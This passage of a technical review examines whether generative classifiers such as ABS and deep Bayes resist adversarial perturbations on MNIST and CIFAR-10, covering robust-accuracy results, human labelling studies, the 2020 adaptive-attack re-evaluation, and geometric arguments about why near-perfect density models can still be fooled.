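| Madry network | 98.8% | 35% (1.4) | 88% (0.34) | 0% (4) |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% (1.3) | 77% (0.44) | 82% (36) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% (2.3) | 8% (0.23) | 78% (22) |

ABS has by far the best result for L2, and both versions of ABS do very well for L0. The Madry network was trained only against L-infinity perturbations, and it is easier to fool than an ordinary network when the attacker may change a few pixels completely. At L2 size 1.5, it kept 88% accuracy under a standard gradient attack but only 37% under the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradient, so testing with a single type of attack is not enough.

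The paper claims state-of-the-art robustness for all three measures, but no single classifier achieves this. Plain ABS is the most robust for L2 but loses almost all its accuracy for L-infinity. Binary ABS does well for L-infinity but has only half of plain ABS's accuracy for L2. An attacker who could choose among the three measures would reduce accuracy to at most 8% for ABS, at most 39% for Binary ABS, and zero for the Madry network. Binary ABS is therefore the best of the three, but 39% is still too low to call it robust.

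Plain ABS is weak against L-infinity attacks because it uses Euclidean distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image an L2 distance of 8.4, while the median successful L2 attack on ABS moves it only 2.3.

Rounding explains much of the difference between the two versions. A change of up to 0.3 can flip a rounded pixel only if its original value was between 0.2 and 0.8, and most MNIST pixels lie outside that range. But rounding helps L2 attacks, because it can enlarge the change they make. Raising nine black pixels to 0.5 is a change of L2 size 1.5, but rounding then turns all nine white, which is a change of size 3.

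The ordinary network with rounded pixels is therefore an important comparison for L-infinity. Rounding raised its accuracy from 0% to 64% without a generative model. Schott and colleagues argued from this that the Madry network does little better than rounding. The same argument applies to their own Binary ABS, whose 77% lies between the accuracies of those two networks. The L2 and L0 results are better evidence for analysis by synthesis, because rounding cannot account for them.

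### Choosing the limit

With L-infinity perturbations limited to 0.3, the Madry network is more accurate than Binary ABS, at 88% against 77%. But the median perturbation needed to change the classification is larger for Binary ABS, at 0.44 against 0.34. The Madry network was trained specifically against perturbations up to 0.3, and its accuracy drops steeply just above that size. According to Schott and colleagues, a limit of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS.

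They are right that one limit can give a misleading ranking, but moving the limit to 0.35 also skews the comparison. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) provides figures for a fairer one. At a limit of 0.4, a network trained for 0.3 kept only 7% accuracy, against 60% for Binary ABS. A network trained for 0.4 kept 90% at that limit and 93% at 0.3. These networks were attacked only with projected gradient descent, so stronger attacks would probably lower their figures. Even so, much of Binary ABS's advantage above 0.3 seems to come from comparing it with a network trained for a smaller limit.

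### Cost and colour images

ABS is slow because it runs a separate search for each class every time it labels an image. With the same settings and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, labeling one image would take about eight million decoder passes. Schott and colleagues note that using one VAE per class does not scale efficiently to more classes or more complex data.

Accuracy was a more serious obstacle than speed. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, ABS labelled 54% of clean images correctly, only eight points more than the 46% that the Madry group's network reached under attack. Schott and colleagues hoped that better generative models, such as flows, would close the gap. Other groups tried flow, energy-based and score-based classifiers on natural images between 2019 and 2022.

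### Perturbations that change the digit itself

All the robust accuracies above count the original label as correct after the attack, which makes sense only if the original digit is still recognisable. Schott and colleagues observed that many of the smallest successful perturbations against ABS made the digit look halfway between two classes. They took this as a sign that the classifier uses features that matter to people, but they based this on example images and did not run a study with human observers.

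Tramèr and colleagues examined the opposite failure, in which a change to an image alters its true class but the classifier keeps the old label. They call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. In one example, changing only 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, yet an overly robust classifier still labels it 3.

They created these images without reference to any particular classifier. For each test digit, they took training images of other digits, applied small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and looked for the closest match. To keep the L0 size small, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried adding only some of them. They used a GAN to help choose the version most likely to belong to the new class. For L-infinity, they blended the original towards the other digit as far as the limit allowed.

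Forty people then labelled a mixture of normal and altered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label different from the original. The L0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing about 26 pixels on average. The automatic L-infinity attack succeeded on 21% at size 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited 50 images by hand, the success rate at 0.4 rose to 88%.

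This makes the high L-infinity figures much less impressive. At a limit of 0.4, Binary ABS keeps the original label on 60% of images under attack, but a person with an image editor can turn most digits into other digits within the same limit. The L0 results have a similar problem. The median successful L0 attack on Binary ABS changes 36 pixels, and changing roughly 26 was often enough to make people see a different digit. The comparison at 12 pixels is probably safer because 12 is well below 26.

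For the images on which people did change their label, Tramèr and colleagues measured how often each classifier agreed with the new one.

| Perturbation | Ordinary network | ABS | Binary ABS | Network trained for L-infinity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 80% | 58% | 47% | 56% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 33% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 51% | 18% | 8% | 16% |

In every row, both versions of ABS agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. The L-infinity rows rest on few images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap from the ordinary network is large. One would expect a classifier that models the whole image to agree with people more often, because if an edit turns a 3 into a convincing 5, the VAE for 5 should fit the image better. One possible reason for the lower agreement is that MNIST contains only centred, tidy digits, so the edited 5 may look unlike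 any 5 that the VAE learned to produce.

Tramèr and colleagues give a more general explanation in terms of distance. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different true label. A classifier that keeps its label for every change up to some size above ε* must be wrong about at least one image. A limit below ε* avoids this error, but the classifier may still change its label after a larger harmless change, such as a slight shift of the whole digit. Avoiding both problems requires a measure of distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification problem, because one stored example per class would then be enough to label every image correctly.

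Classifiers can nevertheless learn to be too robust without losing accuracy on the test set, because the test set has the same regularities as the training set. The number of bright pixels, for example, is generally a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive and survives L-infinity noise of size 0.4. Even a certified network with provable accuracy of at least 87% at size 0.4 agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited images.

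The argument applies less strongly to plain ABS than to adversarial training. Adversarial training uses the same limit for every image, while the (d − r)/2 bound shrinks whenever another class can generate something close to the input. An ideal generative classifier would therefore change its label where a person does. ABS was far from this ideal in the measurements, at least for edits close to real digits.

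### Images on which classifiers disagree

ABS compared better with people when the test images did not start from real digits. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, took pairs of classifiers and generated images on which the two disagreed. For classifiers A and B and digits a and b, they maximised

min{ p_A(a|x), 1 − p_A(b|x), p_B(b|x), 1 − p_B(a|x) }.

This number is high only if A detects digit a and not b, while B detects b and not a. At least one of them must be wrong, and human observers can show which. The images began as random noise, so any recognisable shape in them came from the classifiers. The method also needs no assumption about how large a change can be before the true label changes. Because ABS labels images by searching, Golan and colleagues estimated all the gradients numerically in this experiment.

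Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST classifiers, giving 36 pairs, and selected 20 images per pair. Thirty people viewed these 720 images and 100 normal test digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits. They could give several digits a high rating or rate all ten at zero. The researchers adapted the classifiers to answer in the same form and then measured the correlation between each classifier's answers and each person's.

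| Classifier | All images | Controversial images | Normal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Gaussian density around training images | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| Network trained against L2 perturbations | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Network trained against L-infinity perturbations | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Ordinary network | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |

ABS had the highest correlation overall. When the researchers paired it with a discriminative classifier, the image usually looked to people like the digit that ABS detected. Pairs of discriminative classifiers often produced a meaningless pattern in which each classifier detected a different digit with high confidence. The average answers of other people predicted a person's answers better than any of the nine classifiers did.

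Golan and colleagues tested several other explanations for the advantage of ABS. Ten separate discriminative networks, one per digit, did no better than a single network. Features from a network trained on ImageNet did not help either. Training the ordinary network on letters, scrambled digits and pieces of photographs as examples of non-digits raised its overall correlation with people from 0.516 to 0.592, still well below the 0.699 of ABS. Even then, the network detected digits in some images that people could not read, which fits Revow and colleagues' earlier complaint about rare kinds of junk.

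The classifier in the second row of the table uses no neural network. It places a small bell curve around every training image of a class and adds the curves up. It made 3.21% errors on normal digits, more than three times as many as ABS, but came second on the controversial images. Much of the agreement with people on such images therefore seems to come from having a density for each class, even a crude one. On CIFAR-10, the same method mislabelled 61% of test images and agreed with people least of all the classifiers tested.

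On normal digits, ABS agreed with people less than any discriminative network did. It mislabelled only 1% of the test set, so the difference probably comes mostly from how it spreads its confidence across the digit classes.

The two human studies test different abilities. Many of the controversial images resembled no digit. Pairs of discriminative networks tended to produce such images, and 15 of the 36 pairs were of this kind. A classifier could match people's judgements of these images by giving every digit a low score, which ABS does well. The edited digits of Tramèr and colleagues stay close to real ones, so a classifier has to recognise which small changes matter. ABS was worse at this than an undefended network.

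## 2018 to 2020: the deep Bayes classifier, rejection by likelihood, and the attack that tested them

The ABS classifier of 2018 was slow and inaccurate on colour photographs. In the same year, Li and colleagues developed deep Bayes, a generative classifier that needs about 100 decoder passes per image with ten classes, compared with tens of thousands for ABS. They tested it on photographs as well as digits. They also proposed the threshold on −log p(x) used in the example with two bell curves. In their 2019 conference slides, they answered the question in their paper's title, whether generative classifiers are more robust, with "Yes (when you have a good generative model)". In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked the most robust version and reduced its accuracy to below 5%.

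The real images of a class fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers call this part the manifold of that class. Deep Bayes started from the conjecture that an adversarial image is either truly ambiguous or off the manifold of the class it is mistaken for. By this reasoning, if an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until the classifier labels it a dog, and the result is not ambiguous, a perfect model of dogs would give it an unusually low likelihood. Li and colleagues wanted to know how far this holds for the imperfect models that people can actually train.

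### Scoring a class with ten samples

Deep Bayes is a VAE that models the image x, the label y and a latent vector z together. As with any VAE, the probability of the image together with class c is an integral over all latent vectors that nobody can compute exactly. ABS considered only the best latent vector, while deep Bayes estimates the integral by importance sampling. For each class, an encoder proposes a distribution q(z|x, y_c) over latent vectors that might explain the image as a member of that class. The classifier draws K vectors from this distribution and computes the score

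s_c(x) = log [ (1/K) Σ_k p(x, z_k, y_c) / q(z_k|x, y_c) ].

Dividing by q corrects for the encoder's uneven sampling, because a vector that is sampled twice as often counts half as much each time. The average inside the logarithm is therefore correct in expectation for any K, as long as the encoder can sample every latent vector that contributes to the true value. Bayes' rule turns the scores into probabilities, p(y_c|x) = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

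The estimate can be noisy because the ratios differ by large factors, so the largest one usually determines the score. With K = 2 and log-ratios of −100 and −105, the score is −100.69, and the second sample contributes almost nothing. Another draw for the same image might give −103 and −104, for a score of −103.38. If a competing class scores −102, the label depends on the draw. Li and colleagues used ten samples per class. Unlike ABS, deep Bayes still uses the encoder after training.

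### Seven ways to connect image, label and latent vector

Li and colleagues compared seven ways to factor the joint probability p(x, z, y), each with a different choice of which quantity the model generates from which.

| Name | Factors | Type |
|---|---|---|
| GFZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z, y) | Generative, fully connected |
| GFY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z, y) | Generative, fully connected |
| GBZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z) | Generative, bottleneck |
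| GBY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z) | Generative, bottleneck |
| DFX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z, x) | Discriminative, fully connected |
| DBX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z) | Discriminative, bottleneck |
| DFZ | p(z) p(x\|z) p(y\|z, x) | Intermediate, fully connected |

The generative versions contain a decoder that produces the image. DFX and DBX take the image as given. Their factor p(x) is the same for every class and cancels, so they don't need a model of images. DFZ generates the image, but it predicts the label directly from the image and the latent vector z, and Li and colleagues count it as discriminative for most purposes. In a bottleneck version, the image and the label are connected only through z.

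ABS has the same structure as GFY, in which the decoder receives the label and so can draw each class differently. GBZ, which had the best results, uses one image decoder for all classes, so p(x|z) does not depend on the label. The label enters through p(y|z), a small network that predicts it from the latent vector, and through the encoder, which receives the candidate label. GBZ therefore differs substantially from classification by synthesis, where each class has its own model for reconstructing the input.

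### Three rules for rejecting an input

Li and colleagues added a detector that can reject an image instead of labelling it. They tried three rules:

- The marginal rule is the threshold on −log p(x), which rejects images that are unlikely under every class.
- The logit rule rejects it if −log p(x, y_c) is too high for the class c that the classifier chose. It can reject an image that would be ordinary under another label.
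- The divergence rule compares the classifier's output probabilities with the average output for training images of the chosen class, and rejects the image if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is too large.

The logit and divergence rules get their thresholds the same way as the marginal rule, but with separate statistics for each class. In the experiments, the thresholds were set so that each rule rejected 5% of clean images.

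The divergence rule rejects both uncertain and overconfident answers. In an example with three classes, the average output for class A is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). An output of (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) has a divergence of 0.004 from this average, while a near tie, (0.5, 0.49, 0.01), has a divergence of 0.62. An output that gives each of the other classes a probability of one in a million has a divergence of 0.16, so it is also suspicious. The rule does not use the likelihood of the image and works just as well with an ordinary discriminative network, so any success it has is weak evidence for generative models.

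Each detection rate below is the share of successful adversarial images that a rule rejects. An attacker cares more about the share of all images that the classifier mislabels and the rule accepts, which is (1 − accuracy) × (1 − detection rate).

### Results on digits

On MNIST, Li and colleagues used three gradient-based L-infinity attacks: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent (PGD), and a momentum method that accumulates gradient directions over many steps. For comparison, they included a Bayesian neural network, which switches off random units and averages the results. The table gives clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy under the three attacks at each perturbation size.

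| Classifier | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 98.6% | 87% | 38% | 8% |
| GFY | 99.2% | 80% | 27% | 6% |
| GBZ | 97.5% | 80% | 27% | 6% |
| GBY | 98.7% | 85% | 23% | 2% |
| DFX | 99.1% | 48% | 1% | 0% |
| DBX | 98.9% | 58% | 18% | 6% |
| DFZ | 99.1% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| Bayesian network | 99.1% | 82% | 7% | 0% |

The generative versions are clearly ahead at size 0.2. At 0.1 the Bayesian network does about as well, and at 0.3 the discriminative DBX matches GBZ. Li and colleagues called GBZ the clear winner against PGD, but its accuracy at size 0.3 was 32% under PGD and only 6% under the momentum attack. The adversarially trained Madry network was still 88% accurate at that size in the tests of ABS.

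The claim for deep Bayes therefore rests on a comparison with classifiers that had no adversarial training. *Provably robust deep generative models* (2020) observes more broadly that generative approaches had shown no advantage over adversarial training, and suggests that this is partly because deep generative models are themselves open to attack. Its remedy is to train a VAE with a guaranteed lower bound on the ELBO under perturbations, but this lowers the likelihood for clean images.

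Part of the robustness may come from the bottleneck rather than from modelling images. Under the fast gradient sign method with perturbations of size 0.3, DBX kept 76% accuracy with a latent vector of 16 numbers, but only 20% with 128. The effect was weaker for GBY and unclear for GBZ.

GBZ did much better against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 change instead of working within a fixed limit. At the attack's most effective setting overall, GBZ kept 82% accuracy, while the other classifiers kept 14% to 33%. Successful changes against the generative versions averaged 2.4 to 2.7 in L2 size, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for the discriminative ones. Many of the altered digits looked ambiguous, such as 4s that looked close to 9s, as also happened with ABS.

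The rejection rules gave very different results depending on the attack. Against PGD at size 0.3, the marginal rule caught 84% to 98% of the successful adversarial images for the generative versions, but at size 0.1 it caught only 34% to 58%. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack it caught 11% to 21%, while the divergence rule caught more than 90%. Li and colleagues expected the divergence rule to do well here, because the default form of the attack stops when the wrong label barely wins. The rule detects that narrow margin, which an attacker could widen.

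### Results on photographs

Li and colleagues first tested the classifiers on photographs from only two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and frogs. The four generative versions labelled 89% to 92% of the clean images correctly, and the discriminative classifiers 95% to 97%. Under PGD with an L-infinity perturbation of 0.05, accuracy was 84% for GBZ, 67% to 68% for the other generative versions, 20% for the Bayesian network, and at most 4% for the other discriminative classifiers. The momentum attack lowered GBZ to 72%, but it was still far ahead of the others.

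These percentages presumably exclude images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack, since GFZ's accuracy is 98% under a very weak attack but 91.6% on clean images. As a share of all test images, the 84% for GBZ becomes about 75%.

Rejection by likelihood hardly worked here. At a perturbation size of 0.05, the marginal rule rejected 6% to 13% of the successful PGD images and 5% of clean images. Li and colleagues blamed the per-pixel squared error, which suits pen strokes better than natural scenes.

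For all ten classes of CIFAR-10, the VAE was trained on features from one of the middle layers of VGG16, an ordinary image network with 93.59% accuracy, instead of on pixels. The classifier models p(φ(x)|y), where φ(x) denotes these features, and a reconstruction is good if its features are close to those of the input. Distances between such features agree fairly well with people's judgements of similarity. Clean accuracy was between 88% and 94%, depending on the version and the layer.

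GBZ withstood PGD better than plain VGG16, whose accuracy fell to 0.6% at size 0.02. With features from the ninth convolutional layer, GBZ kept 38% accuracy at 0.02 and 24% at 0.05. With features from a later, more abstract layer, it kept only 6% at 0.02. With the ninth-layer features, the divergence rule caught 93% of the successful PGD images at 0.02 and 98% at 0.05, so only about 2% to 4% of all images were both misclassified and missed by the rule.

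Li and colleagues warned that this hybrid would probably not resist every attack, because VGG16 is an ordinary network that can itself be misled. An attacker might make a barely visible change to an image that gives it VGG16 features typical of another class.

### The case against gradient masking

Deep Bayes draws random samples and combines several terms, so its gradients might have been too noisy for PGD, an attack with full access to the model. To check this, Li and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates the gradient by making random changes to the image and recording the class scores. The table shows the accuracy after each attack, measured on 1,000 random test images for MNIST.

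| Version | MNIST, 0.3: PGD | MNIST, 0.3: SPSA | Airplane or frog, 0.05: PGD | Airplane or frog, 0.05: SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 4.0% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 96.4% |
| GFY | 2.3% | 55.9% | 67.3% | 96.3% |
| GBZ | 29.7% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 95.2% |
| GBY | 7.4% | 71.0% | 67.9% | 96.4% |

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists signs of masked gradients. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, since an attacker loses nothing by ignoring a useless gradient. In Li and colleagues' tests, SPSA, a black-box attack, did far worse than PGD, a white-box attack. L-infinity attacks built on substitute networks also did worse, leaving the generative versions with 42% to 71% accuracy on MNIST at perturbation size 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that the exact gradients were useful and that masking was unlikely to explain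 the robustness.

This conclusion is too strong. The comparison shows that PGD got some useful information from the gradient, but a better attack might get much more. SPSA is a weak baseline here because it had to estimate its gradients from the same noisy scores. Attacks that use substitute networks are not a much better baseline because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, even the best of them typically succeed less than half the time.

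Athalye and colleagues had warned that an attack which relies on a single random sample may misjudge the gradient of a randomised classifier, and an experiment in the appendix of the original paper already suggests that this happened. When Li and colleagues changed PGD to allow for the random latent vectors, accuracy on MNIST at perturbation size 0.2 fell from 57% to 36% for GBZ and from 36% to 22% for GBY. The standard attack had therefore missed many adversarial images. Even before this correction, the white-box accuracies at size 0.3 were too low to call any version robust.

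### The original test against classifier and detector

The same appendix contains an adaptive attack on the classifier and the rejection rule together. A weight λ sets how strongly the attack favors inputs that pass the rule. This table shows results for GBZ with the logit rule on MNIST at size 0.2, and its last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Attack | Accuracy | Detection rate | Wrong label and not rejected |
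|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 57.4% | 66.3% | 14% |
| Allows for randomness, λ = 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| λ = 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| λ = 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| λ = 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

As λ rises, the attack fools the rule more often and the classifier less often. Li and colleagues took this trade-off as evidence that an attacker cannot defeat both at once, but the last column supports a weaker claim. An attacker who chooses λ well gets 22% of images past both, compared with 14% for one who ignores the rule, and trying several values of λ on each image could only raise the 22%.

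On airplanes and frogs, the adaptive attack largely defeated the combination of classifier and rejection rule. At size 0.1, GBY kept 29% accuracy, and the logit rule caught 1.8% of the successful adversarial images, a lower rate than it rejected clean ones. About 70% of images therefore received a wrong label undetected, compared with 38% for GBZ. Li and colleagues suspected that the attack had found a "hole", a region near real images where the model wrongly assigns high density.

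### The 2020 re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, though nearly all had already undergone some adaptive evaluation. They included deep Bayes because it shows how complexity makes a defence hard to test, with its three networks, four terms in each score, random sampling and a detector. They also saw a warning sign in the original results, where attacks with an L-infinity size of 0.5 did not bring the accuracy to zero, even though a perturbation of that size can turn any MNIST image into the same uniform grey.

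They tested GBZ with the divergence rule, which they considered the strongest combination, using the original code and trained models. They limited perturbations to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10 with VGG16 features.

Random changes to an MNIST image, repeated a few thousand times, brought GBZ's accuracy below 50%, mainly because its scores were noisy. Each score used only ten samples, so when GBZ was run repeatedly on the same unaltered test image, it sometimes gave a wrong label, with a probability of 5% to 10%. An attacker could simply resubmit an image until it was mislabelled. An error rate of 5% to 10% is hard to reconcile with the reported clean accuracy of 97.45%, unless it describes only some of the images. More samples per class would reduce the noise but require more computation for every label.

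Tramèr and colleagues then compared the four terms of the score: the error in reconstructing the image, the error in predicting the label from the latent vector, and the log-probabilities of that vector under the prior and under the encoder's proposal. Only the label error mattered for the decision. The other terms were nearly the same for every class, which fits the structure of GBZ, where one decoder serves all classes and can often reproduce an image equally well whichever label is tried. The most robust version of deep Bayes therefore chose its labels mainly with a network that predicts the label from a latent vector, much as a discriminative classifier would.

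An attack on that term alone, with the randomness averaged out, was enough to defeat the classifier.

| | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the detector | Below 5% | Below 5% |
| Share of these attacks that the detector caught | 20% | 10% |
| Success of the final attack on classifier and detector | About 90% per attempt | 100% |

The attack was not designed to pass the detector, but most of its images did. The final CIFAR-10 attack worked as Li and colleagues had feared. It gave the altered image VGG16 features close to those of a genuine image from another class, so everything computed from the features, including the detector's statistic, looked normal. On MNIST, the attack failed the remaining 10% of the time because of the classifier's randomness. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random numbers, which did not change clean accuracy, the attack succeeded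 every time.

On MNIST, the drop in the classifier's accuracy is smaller than it first appears, because the momentum attack in the original paper had already reduced accuracy to 6%. The detector's failure was the larger change. In the original PGD test at size 0.3, about 6% of images got past both GBZ and the divergence rule, compared with about 90% in the re-evaluation.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend identifying which parts of a complicated defence decide the outcome and attacking those directly, because an attack that combines every term and detector in one objective can fail simply because the objective is too hard to optimise. They also recommend trying random noise early, since it exposed the unstable labels here. They found that another of the thirteen defences had the problem that the Carlini–Wagner results had hinted at. Standard attacks tend to produce images with unusually low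 or high confidence, and a detector that learns to recognise these may miss an attack that aims for ordinary confidence.

### Claims that remained untested

The re-evaluation refutes the robustness reported for GBZ with the divergence rule at the two L-infinity limits. It also refutes the argument that the classifier and this detector protect each other. It did not cover L2 attacks, the airplane and frog task, or the GFZ, GFY and GBY versions. GFY and GBY lack p(y|z), the decisive term in GBZ, so an attack on that term cannot be applied to them directly, although PGD had already reduced the accuracy of both to below 10% on MNIST at size 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on ABS.

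The re-evaluation also did not test the marginal and logit rules, which are the ones that depend on the image's likelihood. The evidence against those rules comes from the original paper's results on photographs and from detector-aware attacks on flow models. The re-evaluation did not repeat the comparison with discriminative networks either. Generative versions may still be harder to fool than discriminative networks at small perturbation sizes, but the measurements supporting this used attacks now known to be too weak for GBZ.

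## 2018 to 2021: why a good model of images can still be fooled

The attack that broke deep Bayes in 2020 did not show whether a better model of images would have withstood it. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups studied how good a model would have to be to resist such attacks. They found that a model can be extremely close to the true distribution, by the measure used in training, and still be easy to fool. For some kinds of data, even a classifier based on the exact distribution is easy to fool.

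### The conjecture that adversarial images are improbable

Deep Bayes was one of several defences built on the conjecture that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, the region that real images occupy. Training gives a network almost no information about what lies off the manifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) describes this problem geometrically. If photographs with 3,072 pixel values vary in only 50 independent ways, then 3,022 other directions lead off the manifold. A classifier can label every image on the manifold correctly and still misclassify points just off it. If all adversarial images were off the manifold, a good model of images would catch them by rejecting any input whose −log p(x) was above a threshold.

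In *PixelDefend* (2017), Song, Nowozin and colleagues found the first strong evidence for this conjecture. They trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and so gives an exact likelihood. They then attacked a separate, ordinary network, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The altered images looked the same to people, but their likelihoods were typically several orders of magnitude lower than those of real images. Their detector ranks a new image's likelihood among those of the training images. If only 100 of 50,000 training images are as unlikely as the new one, a genuine image would rank that low only about 0.2% of the time.

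However, the attacks were not designed to evade the PixelCNN, so the experiment gives little evidence about an attacker who tries to keep the likelihood high. Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood, though it reduced the network's accuracy much less. The low likelihood may therefore have been a sign of fine-grained noise in general, whether or not it misleads a classifier.

### Errors on the data manifold

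*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, tested the conjecture on artificial data with a known manifold. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to identify which one. The attack moves a point along its own sphere, so the point stays on the manifold and keeps its true label.

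A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet the attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The geometry of high-dimensional spheres explains how errors can be so rare and so close. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions. However the errors are arranged, the average distance from a random point to the nearest one is at most about

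Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling the distance requires an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. The arrangement that keeps errors farthest away is a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever pole one chooses, so even a small cap comes near most points.

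Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues were careful about extending the result to them. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the nearest error is 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry therefore allows digit classifiers to be much more robust at the same clean accuracy.

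*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary attacks on image classifiers produce inputs off the manifold, but that attacks restricted to an approximation of the manifold also succeed. Robustness to the restricted attacks was essentially the same as generalisation, the ability to label new images correctly. The conjecture that adversarial inputs lie off the manifold is therefore usually right, but an attacker can find exceptions.

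A generative classifier that misclassifies inputs on the manifold may still reject them. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a model could misclassify an input by giving the correct class too little density without giving the other class more. The total density would then fall, and a rejection rule would catch the input. They also noted that the two spheres do not overlap, so a generative model that confuses them is infinitely far from the true distribution by one form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Results on the spheres therefore cannot show whether a model close to the true distribution is safe.

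### A nearly perfect model that can be fooled

Fetaya and colleagues answered this with a counter-example. Write U(a, b) for the uniform distribution over all points whose distance from the origin is between a and b. The true distributions of the two classes are

p(x|0) = λ₁ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₁) U(1, 1 + Δ),

p(x|1) = λ₂ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₂) U(2, 3),

and the classes are equally common. The model q is exact for class 1. For class 0, it ignores the division at radius 1 and spreads the density evenly: q(x|0) = U(0, 1 + Δ).

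One example has 3,072 dimensions, as a CIFAR-10 image does, with Δ = 0.01, λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁸. Class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell around the unit ball, with one point in 10,000 inside the ball. Class 1 lies much farther out, with one point in 100 million inside the ball. The correct label for a point in the ball is therefore class 0, by odds of 10,000 to 1.

The model gets this wrong because volume grows so fast with radius. A ball of radius 1.01 has 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 1.9 × 10¹³, times the volume of the unit ball. If V is the volume of the unit ball, the model's densities inside it are

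q(x|0) = 1 / (1.9 × 10¹³ V) and q(x|1) = 10⁻⁸ / V.

Their ratio favours class 1 by about 190,000 to 1.

Nearly half of all the data lie in the shell, and the model correctly labels these points class 0, since class 1 never occurs there. But each point is within 0.01 of the unit ball, and an attacker who moves it inside gets a confident wrong label. Rejecting low-density inputs doesn't help, because the model's density is about 190,000 times higher at the altered point. The true density is also higher inside the ball than in the shell, so the altered point is still on the manifold.

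By the usual standards this is an excellent model. It mislabels about one unaltered point in 20,000. Its divergence from the truth for class 0 is

KL(p ‖ q) ≈ λ₁ log(λ₁ (1 + Δ)^d) − λ₁ ≈ 10⁻⁴ × 21.4 − 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.002 nats,

where d is the number of dimensions and a nat is about 1.44 bits. Averaged over both classes, the divergence is 0.001 nats. The model's density for class 0 inside the ball is too low by a factor of nearly two billion, but the logarithm shrinks this to 21.4, and only one class 0 point in 10,000 is affected. In the other direction, KL(q ‖ p) is smaller still, at about 0.0001 nats for class 0.

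In this example, the region where the model is both confident and wrong has a tiny volume, but expanding it by 0.01 in every direction makes it cover nearly half of the data. So even when a generative classifier is good, the small volume of this region does not make it hard for an attacker to reach. The effect depends on high dimension. With the same settings but fewer than about 1,850 dimensions, the model would label the ball correctly. More recently, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examined a similar region in ordinary networks, the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and related the dimension of that set to robust accuracy.

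Fetaya and colleagues prove that such a pair of distributions exists for any required closeness, perturbation size and level of confidence, given enough dimensions. A small divergence from the true distribution therefore does not guarantee that a generative classifier is robust or that it can detect attacks. The proof does not show that real models must fail, because its data and model were designed for each other, and nothing suggests that training on photographs leads to this particular mistake. A stronger condition could still give a guarantee, such as a limit on the ratio between q and p at every point for each class, but a good average likelihood on test images does not establish such a limit.

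### What a label is worth in bits

A more practical argument in the same paper concerns how generative classifiers learn. Maximum likelihood training minimises the average of −log p(x, y), which splits into two terms:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x).

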